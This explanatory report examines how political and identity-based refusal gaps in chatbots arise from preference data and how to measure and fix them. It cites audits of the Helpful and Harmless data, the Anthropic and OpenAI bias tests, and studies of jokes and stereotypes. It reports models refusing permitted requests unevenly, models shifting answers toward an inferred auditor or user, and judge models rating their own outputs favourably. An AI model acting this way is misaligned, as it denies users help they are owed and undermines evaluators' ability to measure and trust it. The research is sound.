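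Ordinary accuracy tests can also miss shortcuts. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace trained a simple classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the internal activity of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developer published copies from many stages of its training. The classifier scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even near the start of OLMo's training, when the model had learned almost nothing. After a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, the early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. Much of the classifier's early success had come from vocabulary shared by its training and test prompts. The study did not test which prompts the model refuses.

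### The Helpful and Harmless audit

Chehbouni and colleagues looked for the effects of such shortcuts in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data set, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. In about 73% of the data, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. In the rest, they tried to provoke a model into harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two it gave.

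Anthropic deliberately didn't define harm for its crowdworkers, to encourage variety. Some asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The data don't record how severe each case is, so both kinds of request carry equal weight in training.

The researchers read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 conversations that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, for example because the assistant produced nonsense or didn't understand the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. Being labeled less harmful than another response is therefore poor evidence that a response is harmless.

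The researchers did this coding themselves, with one person per conversation. When they coded 400 conversations a second time, the totals barely changed, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.50. In one political disagreement, the assistant had declined to support the Black Lives Matter movement, saying it would prefer the movement to be more careful and less confrontational. One coder considered this harmful and another acceptable.

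The researchers also counted how often 50 identity terms appeared in the prompts. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness data. A model could learn from this to treat any mention of Muslims as a warning sign.

To test that possibility, they trained three small models with DPO on several versions of the data. One version contained only the helpfulness data, one contained everything, and one left out every example whose prompt included any of the 50 terms. This filter removed about 4% of the full data. The researchers then sampled 25 responses to each prompt in XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Models trained only on helpfulness almost never refused. The others gave these refusal rates:

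| Model | Safe prompts, full data | Safe prompts, filtered data | Unsafe prompts, full data | Unsafe prompts, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Filtering out just 4% of the data reduced GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts by nearly a third. But it didn't reduce Pythia's, and all three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts. Filtering may therefore have made the models less cautious in general, as well as weakening the link between identity terms and harm. Training another copy of each model with the same number of examples removed at random would have helped separate these explanations.

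The differences between groups are more convincing, because each of the 50 terms was tested in the same 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts. The GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts mentioning African Americans and 88% of those mentioning Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

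Many of these refusals had little to do with safety. The researchers detected them by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model fails to understand. For example, when they asked how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films, the GPT-2 model replied that it didn't understand the question, probably because crowdworkers had preferred many unhelpful responses. The user still gets no answer, but to correct the problem, an auditor needs to know that it came from poor responses and not from a strict view of harm.

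The audit provides evidence about identity terms but not about viewpoints, because it didn't compare arguments with their opposites. A model that reacts to the word "Muslim" might refuse a defence of Muslim immigration as readily as an attack on it. The researchers also removed examples instead of changing labels, so the results are more about what the data covered than how crowdworkers judged it.

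The models also date from 2019 to 2023 and are tiny by current standards. Chehbouni and colleagues chose models without extensive safety training so that the effect of the new data would be easier to see. A larger model is probably better at telling a topic from a threat.

### Retraining on balanced and reversed labels

To find out whether a political slant in the labels causes uneven refusals, an auditor can train copies of one model on different versions of the same labels. Suppose the data contain 10,000 comparisons for left-coded requests and 10,000 for matched right-coded ones, with the same preferences as in the first example. The formula predicts these results for a starting refusal rate of 10% and a penalty weight of 0.5:

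| Labels | Annotators prefer refusal (left-coded, right-coded) | Predicted refusals (left-coded, right-coded) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50%, 70% | 10%, 38% |
| Balanced | 60%, 60% | 20%, 20% |
| Reversed | 70%, 50% | 38%, 10% |

To balance the labels, the auditor switches 1,000 right-coded comparisons from refusal to answer and 1,000 left-coded ones from answer to refusal. Switching 2,000 on each side in the same directions reverses the imbalance. Every version has 12,000 comparisons that favour refusal, so a difference between the copies can't come from how many favour refusal. The prompts, their order and the training settings should also stay the same.

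The auditor then measures refusals on matched requests that were not in the training data. The results will rarely match the prediction exactly. Suppose the three copies refuse right-coded requests more often than left-coded ones by 14, 6 and −2 percentage points. Each step lowers the gap by 8 points, so the slant in the labels accounts for 8 of the original 14 points. The 6 points that remain with balanced labels come from something else, such as the starting model or a shortcut.

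The reversed copy is worth the extra work because balancing the labels could shrink the gap just by making the model refuse less overall. A general drop in refusals could not make the model refuse left-coded requests more often than right-coded ones.

Training also involves chance, so the auditor should repeat it. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs of each version, or 15 in total, would give a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference between two versions. Chehbouni and colleagues needed about four hours per run on four graphics processors, so 15 runs with models of that size would take about 60 hours on the same equipment.

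Two more copies would help explain the result. One keeps the original labels but adds harmless prompts until phrases such as "border security" and "refugee rights" appear with harmful labels equally often. If the model trained on this copy shows a much smaller gap, the original model was using such phrases as a shortcut. The other copy switches as many labels as the reversed copy, but chooses them at random, to show the effect of noise. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which aims to make political writing more even-handed, uses a similar control, training one model with descriptions of each article's editorial perspective and another with the same descriptions shuffled. Because reward models can inherit value biases from their base model, the auditor should also repeat the experiment on a second base model.

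In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives. Liberals had rated the responses as less emotionally aware than conservatives had. Across seven base models, those trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored about 5 percentage points higher on that measure than those trained on conservatives' ratings, so a political difference between annotators carried over into the models' behaviour.

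The effect was limited to emotional awareness. The models' responses did not differ significantly in toxicity, and liberals and conservatives had not differed significantly in their toxicity ratings either. In a separate comparison of ways to combine ratings, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating.

All the prompts in this study concerned gender, and the researchers compared groups of annotators, not left-coded and right-coded requests. They didn't measure refusals.

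### Comparing checkpoints

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. An auditor can send the same matched requests to each one and see where a gap appears. Suppose the refusal rate for right-coded requests is higher than for left-coded ones by 1 point after pretraining, 3 points after the model has learned to imitate example responses, 15 points after preference training and 21 points in the public product. In that case, most of the gap appeared during preference training. The last 6 points probably came from outer filters or hidden instructions, and repeating the test with the filters off would show which.

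Pretrained models don't reliably follow requests, so counting their refusals means little. The auditor can instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed refusal and a fixed answer.

A checkpoint comparison shows when a gap appears but not what caused it. Suppose the model refuses 5% of left-coded requests and 15% of right-coded ones before preference training, and annotators prefer refusal 70% of the time for both. Preference training with a penalty weight of 0.5 then raises the rates to 22% and 49%. The gap grows from 10 points to 27 although the labels favor refusal equally on both sides, so the auditor also needs the retraining experiment.

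*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) used checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to find when in training a preference for harmless tasks appears. Each prompt was an unfinished message in which a user describes a harmless task and a harmful one, then flips a coin to choose between them. A model with no preference should assign heads and tails equal probability. The preference for the harmless outcome stayed flat while the model learned to imitate examples, then rose sharply during preference training.

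A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without developing this preference. Its preference data compared the quality of reasoning, while the other model's data compared responses in conversation. This suggests that the content of the preference data matters, not just the training method, although the two models also differed in other ways. The tasks weren't political, so the result doesn't show that a political slant would appear at the same stage.

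Political opinions seem to develop earlier. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the stances of OLMo 3 7B on eight policy issues at four stages of training. The stances leaned in the same direction at every stage and differed only in strength. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data and by 4.5 to 1 in the preference data.

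The model's stances correlated strongly with those in its training data, at 0.92 for the main pretraining data and 0.93 for the preference data. But these correlations are based on only eight issues, and they can't show which training stage had more influence because all the data lean the same way. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an OLMo model's leanings on US Supreme Court cases and its later training data, but the model's preference data contained relevant documents for only 10 of the 32 cases.

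Later training affects other biases to different degrees. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a stereotype score for the small model OLMo 2 1B rose only slightly, from 0.591 before preference training to 0.599 after it. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the overall bias measure for OLMo 3 7B rose from 35.8% to 46.2% during preference training, and to 51.5% after further training. The two studies measured different things, and neither result reliably indicates how later training affects refusals.

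A final checkpoint can also seem balanced while retaining partisan structure from pretraining. In *The Neutral Mask*, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the organisation's own voice, while the finished version described it from the outside. Across 84 prompts, the range of an internal partisan score shrank more than fourfold, but the remaining structure could still produce partisan text if something reactivated it.

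None of these checkpoint studies compared refusals of left-coded and right-coded requests. The OLMo 3 checkpoints are public, so an auditor could make that comparison without training a new model.

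## Measuring uneven refusals in a finished model

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders usually have to test the finished chatbot. They send it matched requests and compare how often it refuses each version. The usual statistics for matched pairs apply. It is harder to decide what counts as a refusal and to make sure the grader recognises refusals equally well on both sides.

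### What to count

If a user asks for a speech against gender quotas, a chatbot may write a neutral summary of the debate instead. It may also write the speech but begin with a lecture on discrimination, or weaken every argument with heavy qualifications. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted responses into compliance, full refusals and partial refusals, which do the task but add a disclaimer or ethical comments.

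Where the auditor draws the line can decide the result. Suppose a chatbot receives 500 matched pairs of requests and responds like this:

| Response | Left-coded requests | Right-coded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 440 | 370 |
| Does the task with a lecture or heavy hedging | 30 | 70 |
| Does a different task | 15 | 45 |
| Refuses outright | 15 | 15 |

An auditor who counts only outright refusals will find a rate of 3% on each side. Counting the changed tasks as well raises the rates to 6% and 12%, and also counting the lectures raises them to 12% and 26%.

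Under the definition used so far, a response that does a different task from the one requested is a refusal. Lectures and hedging need a separate count because the user still gets the requested speech, and some caveats are justified, for example when the request rests on a false claim. The grading instructions in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* likewise treat a response as fully compliant even if it includes warnings or an apology.

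### Checking the grader

A test can produce tens of thousands of responses, so software does most of the grading. Khorramrouz and Levy first searched for stock refusal phrases, which identified about 72% of the responses as full refusals. They then had each chatbot's own model classify the rest. Two graduate students from outside the team labelled 500 responses by hand. The automatic labels matched theirs well, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 92%. The students agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84.

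Phrase searches miss refusals that use unexpected words, and checking the matches by hand doesn't recover them. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) searched about 74,000 responses in 16 languages for phrases such as "I can't help", verified every match, and confirmed 790 refusals. That count is a reliable minimum, but it would miss a chatbot that was asked for a critical article and wrote a neutral one without saying so.

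AI judges can also apply a rating scale incorrectly. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models rate refusals on a five-level scale. The ratings from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.73. Cohere's Command-A had correlations of −0.35 and −0.49 with them because it applied the scale in reverse. A few dozen hand-graded responses would be enough to catch such an error.

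The grader's error rates may also differ between the two sides. If the auditor has graded a random sample from each side by hand, a standard formula corrects for this:

true refusal rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of real refusals that the grader detects, and f is the share of other responses that it wrongly labels as refusals. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of requests on both sides, but its refusals of left-coded requests more often involve doing a different task from the one requested, which is harder to detect. The grader detects 80% of those refusals and 95% of the right-coded ones, with 1% false alarms on each side. The measured rates are 16.8% and 19.8%, a 3-point gap even though the true rates are equal. The formula gives 20% for both.

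### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a public test that other researchers have since adapted. It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests, which cover 150 mostly American topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. The two requests in each pair ask for help from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures:

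- Even-handedness is the share of pairs in which the two responses are similarly helpful.
- Opposing perspectives is the share of responses that acknowledge counterarguments or add caveats.
- Refusals is the share of responses that decline to engage with the request.

Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick also had the highest refusal rate at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost zero for Grok 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

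Anthropic tested Claude with the hidden instructions it uses on its own website, which tell the model to be politically even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any such instructions. Anthropic discloses this and says that instructions can make an appreciable difference. Claude's scores therefore describe its behavior on that website, and it may behave differently in another company's product.

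A model can score 95% and still have a serious problem on a few topics. With 1,350 pairs and 150 topics, there are nine pairs per topic on average, so a model could treat the two sides unequally in every pair on seven topics, such as immigration and abortion, and still score 95%. The score also doesn't show which side the model favours. About 68 uneven pairs would produce the same score whether they split evenly between the sides or all favoured one.

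The refusal rate can also miss one-sided refusals. Anthropic's documentation describes averaging the grader's refusal probabilities over the two responses in a pair, then applying a cut-off of 0.5. If Anthropic took the steps in that order, a pair in which the model clearly refused one side and clearly helped the other would average about 0.5 and could land on either side of the cut-off. An auditor most needs to find these pairs. The even-handedness measure should detect them, but a model that refused both sides would score as even-handed, so an auditor needs both numbers. Because the requests and grading instructions are public, anyone can rerun the test and count refusals separately for each side.

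### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. A GPT-5 model graded each answer for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
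- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to help develop its grading instructions did not score zero. Among the older models, o3 had the worst average, at 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Unjustified refusals were rare.

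Charged liberal questions worsened the answers more than charged conservative ones did in every model family OpenAI examined. The models may have amplified liberal users' views more readily, but a combined score can't distinguish that from scolding those users. The questions may also have differed in how provocative they were. In OpenAI's published example about the US border, the liberal version alleges racism and mentions dying children, while the conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military. A balanced panel could have checked for such differences.

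OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

### What the developers' tests can miss

OpenAI's test consists of questions, while Anthropic's also includes requests for speeches, stories and jokes. A chatbot that answers questions about immigration evenly but declines to write one side's campaign leaflet would do better on OpenAI's test than on Anthropic's. OpenAI's test puts more emphasis on angry users, who may get different responses from those polite users get.

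OpenAI counts a refusal as biased only if its own published rules for model behaviour don't justify it. If those rules were slanted, the refusals they required would not count as biased. A test of labels that checks only whether annotators followed the harm rule would likewise miss a slant in the rule itself.

Both evaluations also concentrate on requests that a chatbot clearly should answer. A model could pass both and still treat the two sides differently on borderline requests, such as a harsh joke about a religion or an angry post about migrants.

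The most common objection is that each company wrote its own standard, trained its model to meet it, and had one of its own models grade the result. As with labels, that grader may share the mistakes of the model it grades.

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models on a smaller set of responses. It agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But most pairs are even-handed, so two graders will often agree by chance. Anthropic also reports a kappa of 0.55 for Sonnet and GPT-5, which, given their 92% agreement, implies that they would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance alone.

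According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Claude marked the pair as uneven. Such a response does a different task from the one requested, so Claude's stricter reading is better for measuring refusals.

Amayuelas and colleagues measured self-grading bias by comparing each judge's verdicts on its own responses with the average verdict of two other judges. Command-A rated its own responses 12.9 points more even-handed than the other judges did. The difference was negligible for Gemini 3 Flash (−0.45 points) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.23 points). Because the bias varies by model, a developer who uses self-grading has to show that it is negligible for the model in question.

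The choice of judge can affect scores more than self-preference does. On the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2%. That 11-point difference is larger than the gaps between most of the models in Anthropic's comparison, so scores from different judges shouldn't be ranked against each other.

### Later results for Claude

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a test with 300 harmful election requests, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or about one mistake in 600. A model can't pass this test by refusing everything or by refusing nothing. But scores this close to perfect leave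 almost no room to detect a difference between left-coded and right-coded requests, so harder cases would reveal more.

Anthropic also said that three outside groups (the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech) were helping it examine more widely how its models handle free expression. Outside review addresses the self-grading objection better than another AI judge would, provided the reviewers can choose their own requests.

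By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting an even-handedness score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website, found no mention of the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error in the Anthropic pages it consulted. It ran its own 36 pairs through two of the models, and a judge from another company rated 34 to 36 of the pairs as even-handed. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 82% to 98%, so this small test neither confirms nor contradicts the 99%.

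System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, provide a little more evidence. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model acknowledges opposing perspectives much more often than Opus 4.7 did, but tends to write overly elaborate refusals. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low over-refusal. Its *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

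A low overall refusal rate limits how large the gap between the two sides' rates can be. If harmless political requests are divided equally between the sides and a model refuses 1% of them, the gap can't exceed 2 percentage points. It could still be much larger on a single topic.

### Refusals that depend on the target or the speaker

Independent researchers have tested requests closer to the boundary of harm. Khorramrouz and Levy wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one asking for stereotypes about a group, and filled each with 41 groups in turn, making 32,800 requests. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. In one example, a model declined to list stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French.

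On average, the models most often refused requests targeting Mexicans, transgender people and Jews, and least often refused those targeting Americans, Canadians, the French, men, women and Taoists. Requests about Christians and atheists were also among the least refused in the religion category. Refusal rates differed significantly between groups for every combination of model and category except GPT-4o and gender.

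A developer should close these gaps by making the model refuse more. The requests were all malicious, so under a rule that protects every group, the model should have refused to stereotype the French too. Refusing fewer requests about Mexicans would also close the gap, but by adding harmful answers. An auditor should therefore state beside every refusal gap whether the rule permits the requests.

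Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, changed the speaker as well as the target. They used 80 templates that asked for a joke from one kind of person about another, then reversed the two. The table shows the difference in refusal rates between the two directions, in percentage points, for some of the most uneven pairs:

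| Joke refused more often | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| White person about a Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| American about a Yemeni | 46.3 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| Man about a woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |

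These are the largest gaps in their categories, so typical ones are smaller. Kim and colleagues report gaps as absolute values, which can't be negative, so chance alone produces some gap. If a model refused half of the requests in each direction at random, 80 templates would give an average gap of about 6 points. Grok's racial gap is larger than that, but most of its other results are not.

The way GPT-4o refused also varied with who was joking about whom. For jokes by white people about Black people, it refused directly in 62.7% of cases. For jokes by Black people about white people, it refused directly in 25.0% of cases and offered a substitute joke in 47.5%.

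Some of this may follow from a rule that gives vulnerable groups more protection. Kim and colleagues' figures offer a way to separate that from unequal treatment of speakers, because they also sent requests that named only a target. Write RR(B) for the refusal rate when the request names only target B, and SE(A→B), the speaker effect, for the change when A is named as the speaker. The gap between the two directions is then:

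RR(A→B) − RR(B→A) = [RR(B) − RR(A)] + [SE(A→B) − SE(B→A)]

Suppose a model refuses 60% of jokes about poor people and 20% of jokes about wealthy people when the request names no speaker. When the request names one, the model refuses 70% of jokes by wealthy people about poor people and 10% of jokes by poor people about wealthy people. The gap grows from 40 points to 60, so 40 points come from the target and 20 from the speaker. A rule that protects poor people could justify the 40 points, but if it doesn't mention speakers, it can't justify the other 20.

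Naming the speaker's identity sometimes had a large effect on refusals. Naming a straight speaker raised Claude's refusals of jokes about bisexual people by 20 points, while naming a blind speaker lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average. The study used demographic identities, so it doesn't measure viewpoint asymmetry. An auditor could measure that by using the same design with "a Labour voter" and "a Conservative voter".

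### Reporting refusals by topic and direction

Amayuelas and colleagues tested political arguments more directly. They asked 11 models from nine developers to write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics, in 16 languages. The models refused to write the case against a position 2.86 times as often as the case for it. The ratio alone is misleading, because refusals were rare and three models produced 84% of them. Each model received about 2,240 requests for each side, which gives these rates:

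| Model | Refused the case for | Refused the case against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.8% | 11.4% | 6.7 points |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.3% | 4.0% | 3.7 points |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 2.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7 points |
| All 11 models | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.5 points |

Only GPT-5.4-mini's gap exceeds five points. Qwen-Plus has a smaller gap but a much higher ratio, at 90 refusals to 7, so an auditor should report both the rates and the ratio.

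The political side of a request to argue against something depends on the topic. In the United States, the case against environmental policies is right-coded, but the case against military operations or tougher security measures is usually left-coded, and few people on either side oppose medical services. The models may have tended to refuse requests to argue against anything that sounded beneficial. Before pooling topics, an auditor should recode each request as left-coded or right-coded for the country concerned.

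The results by topic are more informative about politics. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.5% of all pairs even-handed, but only 60% to 75% of those on gender, immigration and climate change. The other 11 topics all scored above 82%. Across all topics, the uneven pairs favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. Support on gender, immigration and climate change is associated with the left in many countries, so the models generally gave the left more help on those topics. Human graders have not checked these ratings, and the share rated even-handed depends on the judge, but the other two judges also found unevenness on the same topics and in the same direction.

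Refusals explain only part of this, since the four models that almost never refused were also less even-handed on the three topics than on the rest. Mistral Large never refused, but it hedged the opposing case 0.29 points more than the supporting one on a five-point scale. The average difference across all the models was 0.43 points.

Auditors also have good reason to test several wordings per topic, in every language the developer supports. Amayuelas and colleagues measured slant, rather than refusals, by locating each model's neutral writing between the arguments it had written for and against the same topic. The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. But 88% of all the variation was between differently worded requests to the same model, in the same language, on the same topic.

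### Who appears to be asking

A model may also answer a tester differently from an ordinary user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* collected 30,990 answers to survey questions from six models. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

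The researchers then asked the models who the user was likely to be when the prompt didn't say. In 94% of answers, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, they chose the one favoured by Democrats 75% of the time, close to the 87% for an openly progressive user. A model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong, but introducing the user as an academic auditor barely changed the results, which fits the idea that the models had already assumed the user was one.

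The study didn't test refusals, but if they shift in the same way, a test could exaggerate or conceal the gap that users experience. Consider these invented refusal rates:

| Request | User's politics unknown | Conservative user | Progressive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-coded | 12% | 5% | 14% |
| Left-coded | 4% | 6% | 3% |

An auditor who doesn't state the user's politics will report an 8-point gap in refusal rates. But the gap in ordinary use will be closer to 2 points if most right-coded requests come from conservatives and most left-coded ones from progressives. To check for this difference, the auditor should run every pair of requests with and without a stated political identity, and make the requests resemble ordinary use rather than a questionnaire.

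Many chatbots also remember earlier conversations, which a fresh test account doesn't have. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit that used people's own accounts. In the last days before the US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same political questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer without being shown the memory setting.

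Asking ChatGPT the same question twice with memory off showed how much its answers vary without memory. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. These shifts are real but small, and the results are preliminary. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the partisan differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

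This audit didn't measure refusals either, but its design would work for measuring them. Volunteers could send matched requests from their own accounts, with memory on and off. That would also test the product people use, including its hidden instructions and filters.

### From a refusal gap back to the training data

Uneven labels are only one possible cause of uneven refusals. Others include a learned shortcut based on one side's vocabulary, bias in the starting model, a slanted policy that the developer taught directly, a filter outside the model, and a government's censorship rules. The size of the refusal gap doesn't show whether the labels were uneven, because training can shrink a gap in the labels or widen one that was already in the model. A chatbot can therefore treat both sides evenly even if it was trained on uneven labels.

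An outsider can still narrow down the causes:

| Check | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Make the same argument without that side's usual phrases | If the gap shrinks, the model was probably reacting to vocabulary |
| Compare the website with direct access to the model | If the gap appears only on the website, look at hidden instructions and filters |
| Read the developer's published rules | If they require the difference, new labels won't remove it |
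| Send the same pairs to other developers' models | If they show the same gap, one company's annotators are unlikely to be the whole cause |

The cross-language study provides a partial result for the last check. All 11 models it tested were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, even though nine companies in five countries built them. Similar web text, similar harm rules or training data written by the same few models could each produce that pattern. Amayuelas and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to the training data.

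An auditor can attribute a refusal gap to the labels only by sending matched pairs through the original labelling process or retraining the model on corrected labels, and both usually require the developer's help. A precise result makes it easier to ask for that help. For example, if an outsider shows that a model refuses requests for speeches against immigration 8 percentage points more often than requests for speeches supporting it, even when the requests avoid phrases such as "border security", the developer knows which labels to examine first.

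## Correcting the data and the model

A developer that finds its chatbot refuses one political side's requests more often than the other's can close the gap quickly, for example by making the chatbot refuse more of the other side's requests. Making sure it refuses the right requests takes longer, because the remedy depends on what caused the gap.

### Why equal refusal rates are not enough

If a chatbot refuses 10% of left-coded requests and 25% of right-coded ones, refusing either 10% or 25% of both would make the rates equal. But someone has to apply the harm rule to each request to find out which refusals were wrong.

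Suppose the test used 1,000 matched pairs, and reviewers find that the rule forbids 80 requests on each side. The chatbot refused 30 permitted left-coded requests and 172 permitted right-coded ones. It also answered 10 forbidden left-coded requests and 2 forbidden right-coded ones. The developer could close the gap in three ways:

| | Left-coded refused | Right-coded refused | Permitted requests refused | Forbidden requests answered |
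|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 10% | 25% | 202 | 12 |
| Treat the left as the right is treated now | 25% | 25% | 344 | 4 |
| Treat the right as the left is treated now | 10% | 10% | 60 | 20 |
| Apply the rule to each request | 8% | 8% | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows all have a gap of zero. If the chatbot refused 10% of each side's requests, it would answer more forbidden requests than before, even though this looks like a reasonable compromise. It could even reach 10% on each side by refusing 100 permitted requests and answering all 80 forbidden ones.

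### Choosing a remedy

| What the audit found | Where to start |
|---|---|
| A clause covers one side's conduct but not the equivalent conduct on the other side | Rewrite the clause |
| The rule is even, but labellers often marked only one version of a pair | Relabel with a balanced panel |
| The labels are correct, but one side's phrases appear mostly in harmful prompts | Add the missing examples |
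| Careful reviewers from both sides still disagree about an item | Clarify the rule or keep the disagreement in the data |
| A gap remains after retraining on balanced labels | Adjust the reward or train for consistency |
| The gap appears only on the developer's website | Fix the filter or the hidden instructions |

A developer may need several of these corrections, and the order matters. Relabelling the data before rewriting a slanted clause wastes money, because the new labels will be based on the old clause.

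### Rewriting the rule

A more balanced version of the Peking University clause on government credibility might cover both favorable and unfavorable false claims about public bodies.

Narrowing a clause takes less work than widening it, because the developer only has to recheck items that labellers marked harmful under the old clause. After a widening, new violations could be anywhere among the items marked harmless. If a narrowing means that prompts written to break the old clause are now labelled harmless, the developer can use them as examples of requests the chatbot should answer.

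Labellers, especially AI models, may read a rewrite in unexpected ways, so the developer should try each draft on a few hundred matched pairs before paying for new labels.

Sometimes the problem is the answer format. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of disagreement in the hate-speech data set HateXplain, proposes replacing the choice between "hate" and "offensive" with a continuous scale. It predicts, but does not show, that annotators would then disagree less about borderline posts. The harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected offer some support. The yes-or-no verdicts of WildGuard, a safety classifier, differed from people's ratings by an average of 40 points out of 100, slightly worse than random guesses. The probabilities behind those verdicts differed by 36 points.

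### Relabelling disputed items

If labellers applied a fair rule unevenly, a panel with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning people can relabel the affected items. Suppose an audit found a gap on immigration, a topic with 20,000 items in the data. With six panel members per item and 30 seconds per label, the work takes 1,000 hours. At $15 an hour, the rate Li and colleagues paid, it costs $15,000 before training and supervision.

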